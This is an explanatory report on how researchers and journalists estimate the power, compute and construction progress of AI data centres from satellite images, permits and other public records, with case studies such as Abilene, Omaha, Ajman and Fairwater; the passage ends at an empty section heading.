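# Tracking AI data centres from public evidence: what satellite images and permits can and cannot tell governments

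## What is being tracked, and by whom?

An artificial intelligence (AI) data centre is one or more nearby buildings, under a shared owner or operator, that house specialised AI chips. These chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly Nvidia's, or custom designs such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Companies use the sites to run experiments, train AI models and serve the finished models to customers. The definition of "nearby" is a matter of convention. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that runs a free public database of the largest sites, groups buildings less than about 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them.

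In late November 2026 that database held 96 sites with an estimated combined electrical capacity of 19.6 gigawatts (GW), compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. Little public information exists about facilities of this size. The commentator Matthew Yglesias (2026) writes in *There's an awful lot we don't know about data centers* that he dropped a planned article because he could not find out how many data centres companies had built in 2025. Owners announce some sites but not others, and no complete public list exists. Researchers outside companies and governments therefore estimate the size of the sites from satellite images, permits and company statements.

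### Power and compute

Trackers describe a site's size by its electrical power and its compute. IT power is the peak electrical power available to the computing equipment, in megawatts (MW). Total facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The ratio of total facility power to IT power is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). Compute is the capacity of the AI chips to perform calculations. Since chips differ greatly in speed, trackers convert compute into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 chip, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets at 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

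OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips, is a simple example. According to Epoch AI's record for March 2026, the site had two buildings operating, with 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of total facility power, which gives a peak PUE of 1.4. Its chips could perform 5.04 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. Dividing that by the speed of one H100 gives 254,674 H100-equivalents. The site has fewer physical chips than that because its chips are newer and faster than the H100. The six-digit figure is also less precise than it looks. Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, which for 206 MW means a range of about 150 to 290 MW. By late November the site had grown to an estimated 824 MW and just over a million H100-equivalents.

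IT power and compute can rank sites differently. In late November, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, built for the AI company Anthropic, led Epoch AI's list on IT power, with 1,037 MW against 946 MW for Colossus 2, the site of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in Memphis. Colossus 2 led on compute, with 1.11 million H100-equivalents against 818,000. Given the size of the errors, a power gap of about 10% does not settle which site is larger. The difference between the measures is clearer for Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, applied Epoch AI's methods to the campus and estimated that it had up to 286 MW of IT power for AI, about 30% of the figure for Colossus 2, but roughly 7% of its compute. Huawei's chips lag behind Nvidia's in both performance and efficiency, so a comparison based on power alone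 would overstate the campus's compute relative to Colossus 2 about fourfold.

### Why compute attracts governance proposals

Interest in these numbers extends well beyond investors and electricity planners, largely because of an argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The argument starts from the observation that more computing has reliably produced more capable models. The training compute of notable AI systems, meaning the total number of calculations used to train them, had doubled about every six months since 2010. A government that wants to know who can build the most capable systems, or to restrain someone from building them, could therefore focus on the chips.

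A government could also track data, algorithms or people, but chips are easier to track. Anyone can easily copy a dataset or a published algorithm, and there is no good unit for measuring talent. A chip is a physical object that only one party can use at a time, and its owner can exclude others. Chips can be counted, and each has a measurable speed, memory and bandwidth. Their supply also depends on very few companies. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, the Dutch firm ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines on which TSMC relied, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. The Nvidia figure is probably the most outdated, because two of the five largest sites by compute in Epoch AI's list now belong to Google and Amazon, which deploy chips of their own design.

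The remaining property, that large sites are hard to miss, matters most for satellite monitoring. These sites cover the area of several football fields, need heavy cooling and power equipment, and go through a long permitting process. Sastry and colleagues gave the example of an Amazon AI supercomputer with 20,000 H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 MW before cooling. The largest sites of late 2026 have about forty times that power.

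Sastry and colleagues expect governments to also regulate how people use trained AI models, but they doubt that this is enough. A copy of a trained model runs on relatively few chips, and once it is stolen or published, nobody can find every place where it runs. Training takes thousands of chips working together, so it gives regulators fewer and larger targets. Some rules apply above a training compute threshold, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers), and a cluster's speed shows whether it could cross that threshold in a reasonable time. At their theoretical peak speed, Abilene's first two buildings would complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a little over two days, but real runs reach only part of that speed and so take longer.

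Sastry and colleagues list several ways to use compute for governance, from an international chip registry to physical limits on networking between chips, and they disagree about which are desirable. The first and least intrusive is to estimate what AI developers can do from public information about their compute. This is close to what the trackers already do, though it is harder to say whether their work could help verify an agreement between states.

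They acknowledged several weak points. An owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial facility, though no one had yet demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer. Developers might learn to spread training over many sites. Better algorithms achieve more with the same compute, so any compute threshold has to change over time. Some narrow but dangerous models may need little compute.

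A newer difficulty is that companies are seeking smaller sites for ordinary commercial reasons. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) says the two companies have reportedly been looking for sites of 20 to 30 MW because their gigawatt projects are running late. A site of that size matches the Amazon cluster used as an example of a supercomputer in 2024, and would hold more compute with current chips. It may also be in an existing city building, with few visible signs of its purpose. The claim that large sites are hard to miss is therefore stronger for the very largest sites, but covers less of the compute that matters than it used to.

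Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two of the people behind the 2024 argument, have themselves been sceptical about satellites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recounts that they argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all difficult to determine from satellite images. The Federation's report, whose author had worked on Epoch AI's database, concedes that the images cannot show chips, but defends using them to check visible infrastructure and construction progress and to make broad estimates of capacity. At the two sites it examined, in the United Arab Emirates and in Memphis, the images did not always match what the companies had announced. Heim and Pilz disagree with the trackers less than it seems, because they were asking what the images show by themselves, while the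 trackers combine them with other evidence and a good deal of inference.

### The trackers

Epoch AI first built a database of GPU clusters, which now lists more than 500 and relies mainly on company disclosures and press reports. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced its successor on 4 November 2025, with 13 sites, all in the United States. The new database uses satellite images and permits, which let the researchers check capacity and construction progress themselves. It has since expanded abroad, and Epoch AI estimates, with a wide margin of error, that it covered a little under half of the world's AI compute in early December 2026. Anyone can download and reuse the data for free if they credit the source. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at the institute, told 404 Media for *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the data is public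 because insiders already have proprietary data and most other people do not.

Donors fund Epoch AI's data centre tracking. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $2.74 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in March 2026 for a "Public Data Center Tracker", along with much larger sums for general support. The institute also does paid work for governments and for companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and it holds shares in AI and semiconductor companies. It does not lobby or recommend policies. Readers may question its independence because it measures its own clients' sites. However, most of the listed work for AI companies concerns benchmarks and tests of models, and readers can check the calculations because each site in the database comes with its sources and a calculation sheet.

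The main alternative is a commercial product, SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*. It covers more than 5,000 facilities (an earlier product page gave over 3,000, and another version gives more than 6,000), with forecasts to 2032. It draws on property records, permits, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images analysed with the help of software. Cloud companies, chip and equipment makers, and investors buy it to learn which competitor is short of power or which project is late. They receive a spreadsheet with quarterly updates, separate from the firm's newsletter. SemiAnalysis says it can work out how many of OpenAI's and Anthropic's megawatts in each building are used for training and how many for inference (running finished models). Epoch AI describes the arrangements between AI companies and data centre owners as often secret. SemiAnalysis may have better sources, but only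 its customers can compare its numbers with what they know.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which works for the US Department of Energy, tracks American data centres of every kind for utilities and water suppliers. PNNL's *Mapping the Future of Data Centers* (2026) presents a free atlas of these sites and the fibre, electricity and water that serve them, and projects where new large sites are likely to be built. The underlying dataset, PNNL's *IM3 Open Source Data Center Atlas*, takes its locations from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers edit, and PNNL warns that some sites may be missing. The dataset gives each facility's location, operator and floor area, but not its power or compute, so for governing AI it is useful as a starting point but not much more.

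Newspapers and campaigners have made their own counts. Business Insider located sites through the air permits that large backup generators require. The Washington Post published an investigation with satellite images in September 2026. Davis's summary of it, in *AI Data Centers Are Replacing Farms, Forests, and Desert* (2026), reports nearly 100 hyperscale (very large) data centres operating in the United States, 120 under construction and 460 more in planning. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), which focuses on emissions, counts 177 GW of gas-fired capacity that developers plan to build to supply data centres. Satellite companies also sell images for tracking data centres. Satellite Vu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* offers investors heat images to check whether a site has started operating, but it is a vendor's pitch and not an independent test.

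These totals count different things, so they are not interchangeable. Epoch AI counts AI sites around the world, starting with the largest, PNNL counts any data centre in one country, and the Post's figure leaves out everything below hyperscale. Even two lists of the largest AI campuses can disagree, as *Data Centers 2026*, from the trade newsletter Data Center Richness, found when it compared SemiAnalysis's list with Epoch AI's. SemiAnalysis treats Google's buildings around Columbus, Ohio, as one cluster of more than 1 GW, about half of which serves AI. A narrower boundary would split the same buildings into several medium-sized sites.

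Intelligence agencies presumably watch data centres too. States can monitor one another without cooperation, using their own satellites and other methods known in arms control as national technical means. The agencies' findings on AI sites are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies know much more than Epoch AI does.

### From buildings to activity

Public trackers infer nearly everything they say about compute in several steps, as the entry for Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, shows. The researchers first have to distinguish the data centre from a warehouse, which looks similar from above. A modern AI data centre usually has cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators along its walls, and an electrical substation close by. The researchers then count the cooling units. One of the Omaha buildings has seven cooling towers, with two large fans each.

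A data centre's cooling equipment indicates how much power it can use, because the electricity that chips consume becomes heat that the equipment must be able to remove. A statistical model uses the type and number of cooling units, and the size of their fans, to produce an estimate in megawatts. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* put the site's IT power at 237 MW in September 2026, with a likely error of a factor of 1.4. Permits and company statements, where they exist, can narrow the range.

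The next step is to estimate the type and number of chips, which no image shows. Unless a company has disclosed them, Epoch AI infers the type from what the owner was acquiring shortly before the site opened, then estimates the number by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs. At Omaha, this produced a mixture of four types of TPU and a total of 199,000 H100-equivalents. Any error in the power estimate carries over into this total, and a wrong guess about the chips adds a second error. When a company reveals how many chips it has installed, Epoch AI can instead calculate the power from the chips, and it trusts that result more than the one based on cooling.

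Users are harder to identify than owners. Epoch AI names an owner of the chips for 86 of its 96 sites and a user for 71, and labels each name confident, likely or speculative. The Omaha entry names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative, even though Google owns the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, so ownership reveals even less about them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025. The range is wide mostly because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

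The last link in the chain is activity, meaning whether the chips are running and what they are running. Capacity sets only an upper limit on this, since these sites' average power consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity. A data centre used to train a new model can look the same from orbit as one used to answer questions from the public. Sastry and colleagues noted that finding a data centre does not identify the models inside, and that learning more would require the owner to monitor and report how customers use the machines.

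## What do satellite images show of a data centre?

Satellite images show a data centre's buildings, the machinery around them and the progress of construction, but not the chips or their activity. Trackers mainly use optical imagery, which records reflected sunlight and looks like an ordinary photograph. It requires daylight and a clear sky, and does not show the inside of a finished building.

### Resolution, price and timing

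The detail in an optical image depends mostly on its resolution, the width of ground that each pixel covers. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10 m, so a building covering 100,000 square metres fills about 1,000 pixels. This is enough to show when crews clear land and large buildings appear, but not to make out individual machines. The cooling towers at Google's Omaha site, for example, have fans 5.5 m across, about half the width of one pixel.

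The commercial images that trackers buy typically have a resolution of 30 to 50 cm. At 50 cm the same fan is 11 pixels wide, and at 30 cm it is 18. The Federation of American Scientists considers 50 cm enough to recognise the main features of a data centre. Some cooling units have many smaller fans, which can be told apart only at about 30 cm or finer. Epoch AI prefers these sharper images for counting fans.

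The phrase "high resolution" can be misleading. The Federation uses it for anything finer than 1 m, but *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (Holm and Masri, 2026), a webinar from the Center for Progressive Reform, uses it for free images at 10 m. These images suit the webinar's purpose of comparing the same land a year apart, but are too coarse to count cooling units.

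Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation, and a recent high-resolution image can cost several thousand dollars. At $1,000 an image, photographing all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database every month would cost about $1.15 million a year. Google Earth displays many older commercial images for free, but users cannot choose when they were taken. Epoch AI buys existing images and pays satellite operators to take new ones, but it still has few images of some very large sites. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* listed three high-resolution images of that campus in Mississippi, and Epoch AI's *Amazon Ridgeland* listed two of its sister site nearby.

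Gaps between images make dates uncertain. At Ridgeland, Epoch AI recorded a completed roof on one building on 4 October 2025. In an image from 14 May 2026, four buildings looked finished and had their backup generators. Epoch AI counts them as operational from 15 May, but they could have started operating months earlier.

Free Sentinel-2 images can fill some of these gaps because they cover the same places frequently, but clouds and smoke can block the view. The software that Holm and Masri presented picks the least cloudy image from a 30-day window, so a date based on that image could be wrong by weeks. The Federation says satellites pass often enough that a buyer can always find an image of a site, but it considers cloud a significant barrier in rainy regions.

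### How to recognise an AI data centre

The main hall of a data centre is usually the largest building on its site and often has a flat, pale roof. A building surrounded only by lorries and loading bays is probably a warehouse. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, generators and a substation together, because an analyst can easily mistake any one of them for something else.

Cooling equipment generally appears as rectangular units with fans on top, which sometimes look like dark holes. Cooling towers have a few large fans each and stand in rectangular clusters. Air-cooled chillers, which blow air over a coil filled with refrigerant, are box-shaped and have many small fans in a grid (24 per unit at Abilene). Analysts need to identify the type because Epoch AI uses a different formula for each to estimate megawatts from cooling equipment. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors, so often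 only their cooling towers are visible.

Backup generators, which usually run on diesel, are narrow rectangular boxes without fans. A single one could be mistaken for a shipping container, but a group is recognisable because the generators stand in evenly spaced rows along the walls of the main hall, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks. Gas turbines that supply a site's main power are larger and have round exhaust stacks and square air filters. Many data centres have no turbines, because their electricity comes from power plants elsewhere.

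A substation changes the voltage of electricity from the grid and distributes it to the buildings. In the United States it is usually an open grey lot with box-shaped transformers, thin steel frames and cables. A switchyard looks similar but only reroutes power, so it generally has no transformers. A substation near a data centre may serve a neighbouring factory instead, and where the cables run underground, an image does not show which building they feed.

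These descriptions come mostly from American sites, and designs elsewhere differ. In China a rectangular building often covers the substation, and the only visible clue is the cables coming out of it. Substations in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates may also be indoors. Designs also vary between companies. Amazon owns the largest site in the database by IT power, and its standard building can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Yet the building has no obvious cooling fans on the outside, which are the most useful visual clue. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

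Neither the Federation's report nor Epoch AI's methodology gives an error rate for recognising data centres this way. The evidence that the method works comes from individual cases, and analysts already had some reason to look for most of those sites.

### Finding Amazon's sites in Mississippi

For example, Epoch AI used written sources to find Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi. The researchers learned from a New York Times report that Amazon had data centres in the state. They then read that some of these were in Madison County, an area small enough to search by eye.

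Epoch AI's researchers looked at a large part of the county in Google Earth and noticed a wide stretch of freshly cleared land. Zooming in, they found long buildings that could be data centres. The buildings matched a sharper image of an Amazon data centre that the researchers had already identified in Indiana, which they treated as confirmation.

The resemblance to the Indiana site is good evidence that the buildings belong to Amazon, since the company repeats its designs, but it does not show what is inside them. Epoch AI infers that the chips are Trainium2 and labels Anthropic's use of the site speculative. It also lists the cooling type as unknown, so the identification relied more on this resemblance than on a full set of visible features.

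The sites were also public knowledge. *Amazon Web Services Breaks Ground on Largest Economic Development Project in Mississippi* (Office of Governor Tate Reeves, 2024) reported the groundbreaking on 20 May 2024 for Amazon's planned $10 billion investment, which covered two industrial parks in Madison County. Earlier, when the governor signed the legislation for the deal, *Gov. Reeves signs legislation bringing $10B investment from Amazon Web Services* (Hattiesburg Patriot) named both locations, including a property near County Line Road in Ridgeland. Anyone who had found that article could have skipped most of the search. The images were more useful for showing which buildings existed and how far construction had progressed.

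Some discoveries depend less on published clues. Epoch AI found Amazon and Microsoft sites it had not known about while looking for one of the sites of Meta's Prometheus data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio. Here too, the researchers were already looking in the right area. Searching a whole country without such a lead is much harder, and the Federation describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual.

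### Construction stages

Satellite images show construction better than they show what a finished site does. The Federation divides construction into eight stages: site clearing, planning of the data hall, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of cooling and electrical equipment, and commissioning (testing the equipment and starting it up).

Sentinel-2 images are good enough to show when land was cleared and when buildings appeared, but analysts need sharper images to see the equipment. Images taken before the roof goes on are especially informative, because the foundations may show how the owner plans to arrange the rows of racks that hold the chips. The Federation suggests that analysts could use this layout to estimate capacity, though it did not test the idea.

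Dates from satellite images can be quite accurate for the early stages of construction. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* puts the start of land clearing at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, at 14 July 2023. Microsoft scheduled clearing and grading to start that month, according to its *Mount Pleasant datacenter project update*, a log for local residents.

Images are less reliable for dating the end of construction. On 26 September 2025, the cooling equipment and backup generators of Fairwater's first building all looked complete from above. Epoch AI counts the building as operational only from 16 April 2026, nearly seven months later, a date taken from a Microsoft social media post. Microsoft's statements also leave some room for interpretation, since the company started up equipment in April but announced on 23 June that the facility was "now fully operational"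 (Microsoft, 2026).

Where no such statement exists, Epoch AI has to estimate the delay between a visible stage and operation. It estimated that the first five buildings at Amazon's Madison Mega Site began operating on 23 June 2025, about five months after their roofs were complete. An October image showed cooling equipment and generators at all five, but not whether the chips were running. Epoch AI allows nine months for the next two buildings, whose roofs were complete in June 2026, based on the pace at Amazon's Indiana site. Five buildings account for an estimated 284 MW of IT power at this site, so an error of a few months in the start date can considerably affect estimates of how fast compute is growing.

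### The Ajman data centre

The Federation's 2026 study compared images of a data centre in Ajman, an emirate of the UAE, with the company's account of its progress. The company, Khazna Data Centers, is a large Middle Eastern developer that planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each, or 100 MW in total. The study used eight free images, six from Google Earth and two from Sentinel-2.

| Date | Source | What it showed or stated |
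|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | Google Earth | Two fenced construction yards and temporary storage units |
| 14 October 2024 | Sentinel-2 | Outline of the site and disturbed ground |
| 15 October 2024 | Khazna | Construction has begun; operation due by the third quarter of 2025 |
| 16 November 2024 | Google Earth | Early stages of a paved road |
| 3 April 2025 | Google Earth | Incomplete foundations, with bare ground to the east |
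| 21 April 2025 | Khazna | Steel structures complete; initial phase due in December 2026 |
| 28 May and 10 June 2025 | Google Earth | Pale material, probably concrete, over a black base layer |
| 22 August 2025 | Google Earth | Metal supports nearing completion, with the eastern end still exposed |
| 13 November 2025 | Sentinel-2 | Significant progress on the roof |

Khazna's first claim was accurate, as the image from the previous day already showed disturbed ground. The Federation disputed the April 2025 statement, concluding that the steel structures could not have been finished because the foundations were still incomplete on 3 April. It suggested that the company was being optimistic or had timed the announcement to make the project look more advanced than it was.

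The 3 April image is weak evidence by itself because it was taken 18 days before the statement. The next image in the study was taken 37 days after the statement. A free Sentinel-2 image from late April might have shown whether the eastern part of the site was still bare, but the study doesn't include one. The later images are stronger evidence. If the metal supports visible in August were the "steel structures", they were still nearing completion about four months after Khazna had called them complete.

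However, the Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by the term. TradeArabia's *Khazna breaks ground on two data centre facilities in Abu Dhabi* reproduces the company's sentence, which opens with "With the steel structures now complete". The phrase need not mean that the frame of the whole building was standing. Khazna could have been referring to the first section of the building, or to steel that it had manufactured but not yet put up. The images show that the frame was unfinished, but not whether Khazna's statement was false. A regulator checking such statements against images would have to define each construction stage in advance.

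The evidence on the schedule is clearer. In an interview with Cabral (2024), published as *Abu Dhabi's Khazna unveils UAE's largest data centre*, Khazna's chief executive discussed the original target of the third quarter of 2025. That allowed less than a year from the announcement, whereas data centres typically take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. The image from November 2024 showed little more than the beginnings of a road, which gave outsiders reason to doubt the target about five months before the company moved the date in April 2025. In October, S&P Global (2025) described the site as still under construction and expected it to open by the second half of 2026.

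### The pause at Fairwater

Images can also show that construction has stopped, but not why. In its methodology, Epoch AI uses Fairwater as its example of a site where plans changed, and notes in a caption that the second phase "paused construction in January 2025". The date is right, but construction resumed long ago.

Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft Pauses Construction on Second Phase of Wisconsin Data Center* (2025) reported on 3 January 2025 that Microsoft had paused work on two areas of 115 and 791 acres, while the first phase continued. Microsoft said it was reviewing the project's scope and "recent changes in technology" that might affect the design. The station's *Microsoft pauses construction on parts of Mount Pleasant site again* reported that by 21 March preliminary work in these areas had restarted and then stopped again. Microsoft gave no reason for the second pause. In February,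 the investment bank TD Cowen had reported that Microsoft was cancelling leases elsewhere and might have more data centres than it needed. A satellite image of the idle ground would have been consistent with either a redesign or a fall in expected demand.

Microsoft announced in its log that contractors would begin foundations and steel for the second phase on 1 November 2025. By March 2026 it described this work as ongoing, with completion due in early 2028. Images support the account of a restart. Epoch AI recorded steel framing on Fairwater's second building in January 2026 and an almost complete shell by mid-May. To the northwest, crews had replaced the grading for the original design with grading for nine new buildings. The new layout is consistent with Microsoft's explanation that it was changing the design, and suggests that the company was not retreating from the site. A forecast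 based on the layout visible in 2025 would therefore have been wrong.

Satellite images have also shown construction restarting at several sites at once. Construction Owners' *Microsoft Data Center Construction Restarts in North Carolina* (2026) reports that Aterio, a company that sells data on construction projects, detected new activity at three Microsoft campuses in Catawba County in January and February 2026. There had been little activity at the sites for about seven months. Aterio inferred from the timing that the restart was coordinated, which is plausible, but only Microsoft's plans could confirm it.

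## What do permits and other public records add?

Permits and other public records can show what a developer plans to build, often before satellites have anything to photograph. They may also name the owner and give the exact capacity of equipment. Their main weakness is that they describe what a company has requested or received permission to do, which can differ from what it builds.

### Air permits

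Air permits are the most useful records for estimating a data centre's power. In the United States, operators generally need a permit from a state or local agency before they install large polluting equipment such as backup generators or gas turbines, so these documents can appear long before a site opens. The permit usually lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. According to Epoch AI, the application may also include blueprints, the address, the owner and the number of planned buildings.

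Permits can be more specific than company announcements. Michael Thomas, who runs the market research firm Cleanview, reviewed hundreds of permits for *Bypassing the Grid*, a study of data centres with their own power plants. He reports that air permits often name turbine models and capacities that press releases leave out. Investors also read permits. In *Buried in Stargate's Permits*, Koppelman, Daldrup and colleagues identified a generator engine in the permits for OpenAI's Stargate project that almost no company except Generac sells. Their publisher had a financial interest in the finding because its affiliated fund had bet on Generac's shares.

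The pollution limits in a permit are less informative than the equipment list. Data centres in Oregon need to run their generators for about 12 hours a year for maintenance, and the state's permits set limits for these runs, according to OPB's *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators* (2026). Such limits do not indicate how much electricity a site uses during the rest of the year.

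Permits can also be out of date. A permit may list generators for a building that the company later redesigns or never builds. Epoch AI still considers permits one of the most reliable sources on future plans.

### Estimating power from backup generators

Backup capacity is the number of generators multiplied by their rating, so a permit for 50 generators of 3 MW each means 150 MW. Operators usually install more than they need, so that the site keeps running if a generator fails. In an older review of Amazon's permits in northern Virginia, Insider reported that data centres generally use at least 60% of their backup capacity. On that basis, the example site would need 90 to 150 MW of total facility power. With a peak PUE of 1.4, its IT power would be 64 to 107 MW.

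Insider counted 102 Amazon data centres in the region, including planned ones, with more than 4.6 GW of emergency generators. By the same rule, the data centres would need roughly 2.8 to 4.6 GW once they were all running.

The upper limit holds only if the generators can supply the whole site. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centres. If the 50 generators could supply only a third of the site's peak power, the site would need 450 MW, three times the supposed maximum. An owner may accept partial backup because the site has its own power plant, or because some of its work can wait, such as a training run that can be restarted from a saved copy. The generator list does not show whether the backup is full or partial, so analysts have to compare it with other evidence, such as the cooling equipment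 or the grid connection.

### Business Insider's map

Business Insider applied the generator method to the whole United States. Its reporters requested air permits for backup generators from all 50 states and Washington, DC, and used them to map data centres, identify the owners and estimate electricity use. The first version of the map, in 2025, had 1,240 sites. marksblogg's *American Data Centers* (2025), a technical blog post about the underlying data, notes that the reporters also traced the names on the permits to parent companies.

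A further 176 data centres received permits in 2025, bringing the total in Business Insider's *See if there's a data center near you* (2026) to 1,416 built or approved for construction, in 45 states and Washington, DC. Business Insider's *US Data Center Power Use Set to Jump 50%* (2026) estimates that they will use between 224 and 359 terawatt-hours of electricity a year if all of them come online. That is an average of 26 to 41 GW. QTS, a large data centre operator, objected that it currently uses less than the estimates, which are projections of future use.

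The companies' own counts provide a partial check on the map. Equinix, which rents out data centre space, says it had 79 data centres built or under construction at the end of 2025, but Business Insider found permits for only 56. Unless the two count buildings differently, the method missed more than a quarter of Equinix's sites. Business Insider counted 38 Meta data centres in the country, but Meta says it has 28 and that some of the others are offices. Including the disputed sites hardly affects the power estimate, because they account for only 0.2% of Meta's total.

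The map is least reliable for the largest AI sites. Business Insider acknowledges that xAI's complex in Memphis and Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana look far smaller than they are because they lack permitted diesel generators. Meta had permits for four data centres with their own power plants, but two are missing from the analysis because Meta disclosed no plans for backup generators there. The map also covers data centres of every kind, so a user would need other evidence to identify those that house AI chips.

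### Land, building, water and tax records

Property records can reveal a project before the developer applies for any permit. In Sedgwick County, Kansas, they showed that a developer had bought or agreed to buy more than 300 acres for a proposed data centre. But the size of a property is a poor guide to how much power a data centre will need, because the developer may use only part of the land. In June 2026, the investor Kevin O'Leary pledged to roughly halve a proposed 40,000-acre project in Utah after local opposition.

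Building permits and planning documents are more specific about size. Those for Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin describe nine data centre buildings with a combined footprint of over 5.2 million square feet (about 480,000 square metres). Such documents usually appear before construction and can become outdated, as they did when Fairwater's layout changed.

Water records can show what kind of cooling a company plans and how much water the site will need. A permit document for one of Google's buildings in Omaha lists the cooling system's capacity as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW of heat. This figure measures the water circulating through the system, not the water consumed. It amounts to 208 million gallons a day, whereas Business Insider reports that some of the largest data centres use up to several million. An air-cooled site may need little water even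 if it uses a lot of power, so low water use does not imply a small data centre.

Tax agreements usually follow negotiations with a local government over what the developer will build and pay. Epoch AI used one for Crusoe's Goodnight data centre. Some include figures that outsiders can use to estimate electricity use. In De Soto, Kansas, a developer agreed to pay the city a fee of 3.75% on all the electricity it uses. According to a report for local planners, the fee is expected to raise $1.5 million a year. If the fee applies to the electricity bill, the bill would be about $40 million. At 6 to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the site would draw an average of 46 to 76 MW. This estimate depends on the accuracy of the revenue forecast, and developers have a reason to present large benefits when they seek a tax concession.

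### Utility statements and grid requests

Utilities sometimes state how much power they will supply to a site. In July 2024, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW) published an annotated satellite image of xAI's data centre showing an existing 8 MW substation and a planned 150 MW one. The Federation of American Scientists compared the image with MLGW's May 2025 statement that xAI was receiving 150 MW, 8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from the new one. xAI had asked for another 150 MW, which MLGW expected to provide that autumn. These figures are more precise than an estimate from an image, but they cover only grid electricity, so a site that also runs its own turbines can use more.

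Requests for a grid connection appear earlier, because utilities must study which new lines and transformers a large customer would need. Approval can take up to a decade, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). In late 2025 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was receiving dozens of new requests from data centre developers each quarter (Foxhall, Mahajan and Ford, *An unprecedented data center boom means new challenges for Texas*, 2026). MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has reported on planned large loads, many of them data centres.

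A grid connection request is weak evidence that anyone will build a site. Developers can apply in several places for one project and choose the fastest connection, so adding up requests may count the same data centre more than once. Requests are also hard to link to a location. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* points out that data centre projects, unlike power plants, have no public queue to download.

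### Planned gas plants

Long waits for grid connections have led many developers to plan their own gas plants. These plants are often "behind the meter", meaning they supply the site directly rather than through the public grid. They need air permits, which give trackers another way to find large data centres and estimate their planned size.

Several groups counted these plants in 2026. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports a worldwide count by the research firm BloombergNEF. *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026) uses the database of Global Energy Monitor, a non-profit that tracks energy projects. Cleanview has published more than one count.

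| Date in 2026 | Source | Scope | Planned | Under construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Bloomberg | On-site gas, worldwide | 114 GW | About 7.5 GW | 2 GW |
| Middle of the year | Thomas (Cleanview) | On-site power of all kinds, US | About 90 GW in total | About 1 GW | About 2 GW |
| August | Martos | Gas plants mainly for data centres, US | 189 GW | 16.9 GW | Not counted |
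| October | Newsroom America, with Cleanview data | On-site gas, US | Over 115 GW | 15.8 GW | 4.9 GW |

The figures differ partly because Martos includes plants that serve data centres from outside the site, while Cleanview counts only those on site. They probably also define construction differently. Cleanview's figure rose from about 1 GW to 15.8 GW within months, which is hard to explain by new building alone.

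Not all the counts are independent, either. The Better Data Center Project's figure of 177 GW is close to Martos's total, but it appeared in Earthjustice's joint report *The AI Gas Rush* (2026). That report draws on data from Global Energy Monitor and Cleanview, so the agreement is only weak confirmation.

In all the counts, planned capacity far exceeds operating capacity. In the mid-2026 Cleanview study, 36% of the capacity had permits and 60% existed only as announcements or early plans. Martos found that more than half of the data centre projects had not named a maker for their turbines or engines, and called it "nearly impossible" to guess which proposals would go ahead. A permit makes a project more credible, because the developer has had to specify equipment and submit it for review, but the plant can still fail to get fuel. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*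 (2026) reports that in July 2026 New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline meant to supply on-site power. Thomas describes a blocked pipeline in the state as a major setback for a Stargate site that had planned a 2.45 GW plant.

### What keeps records from view

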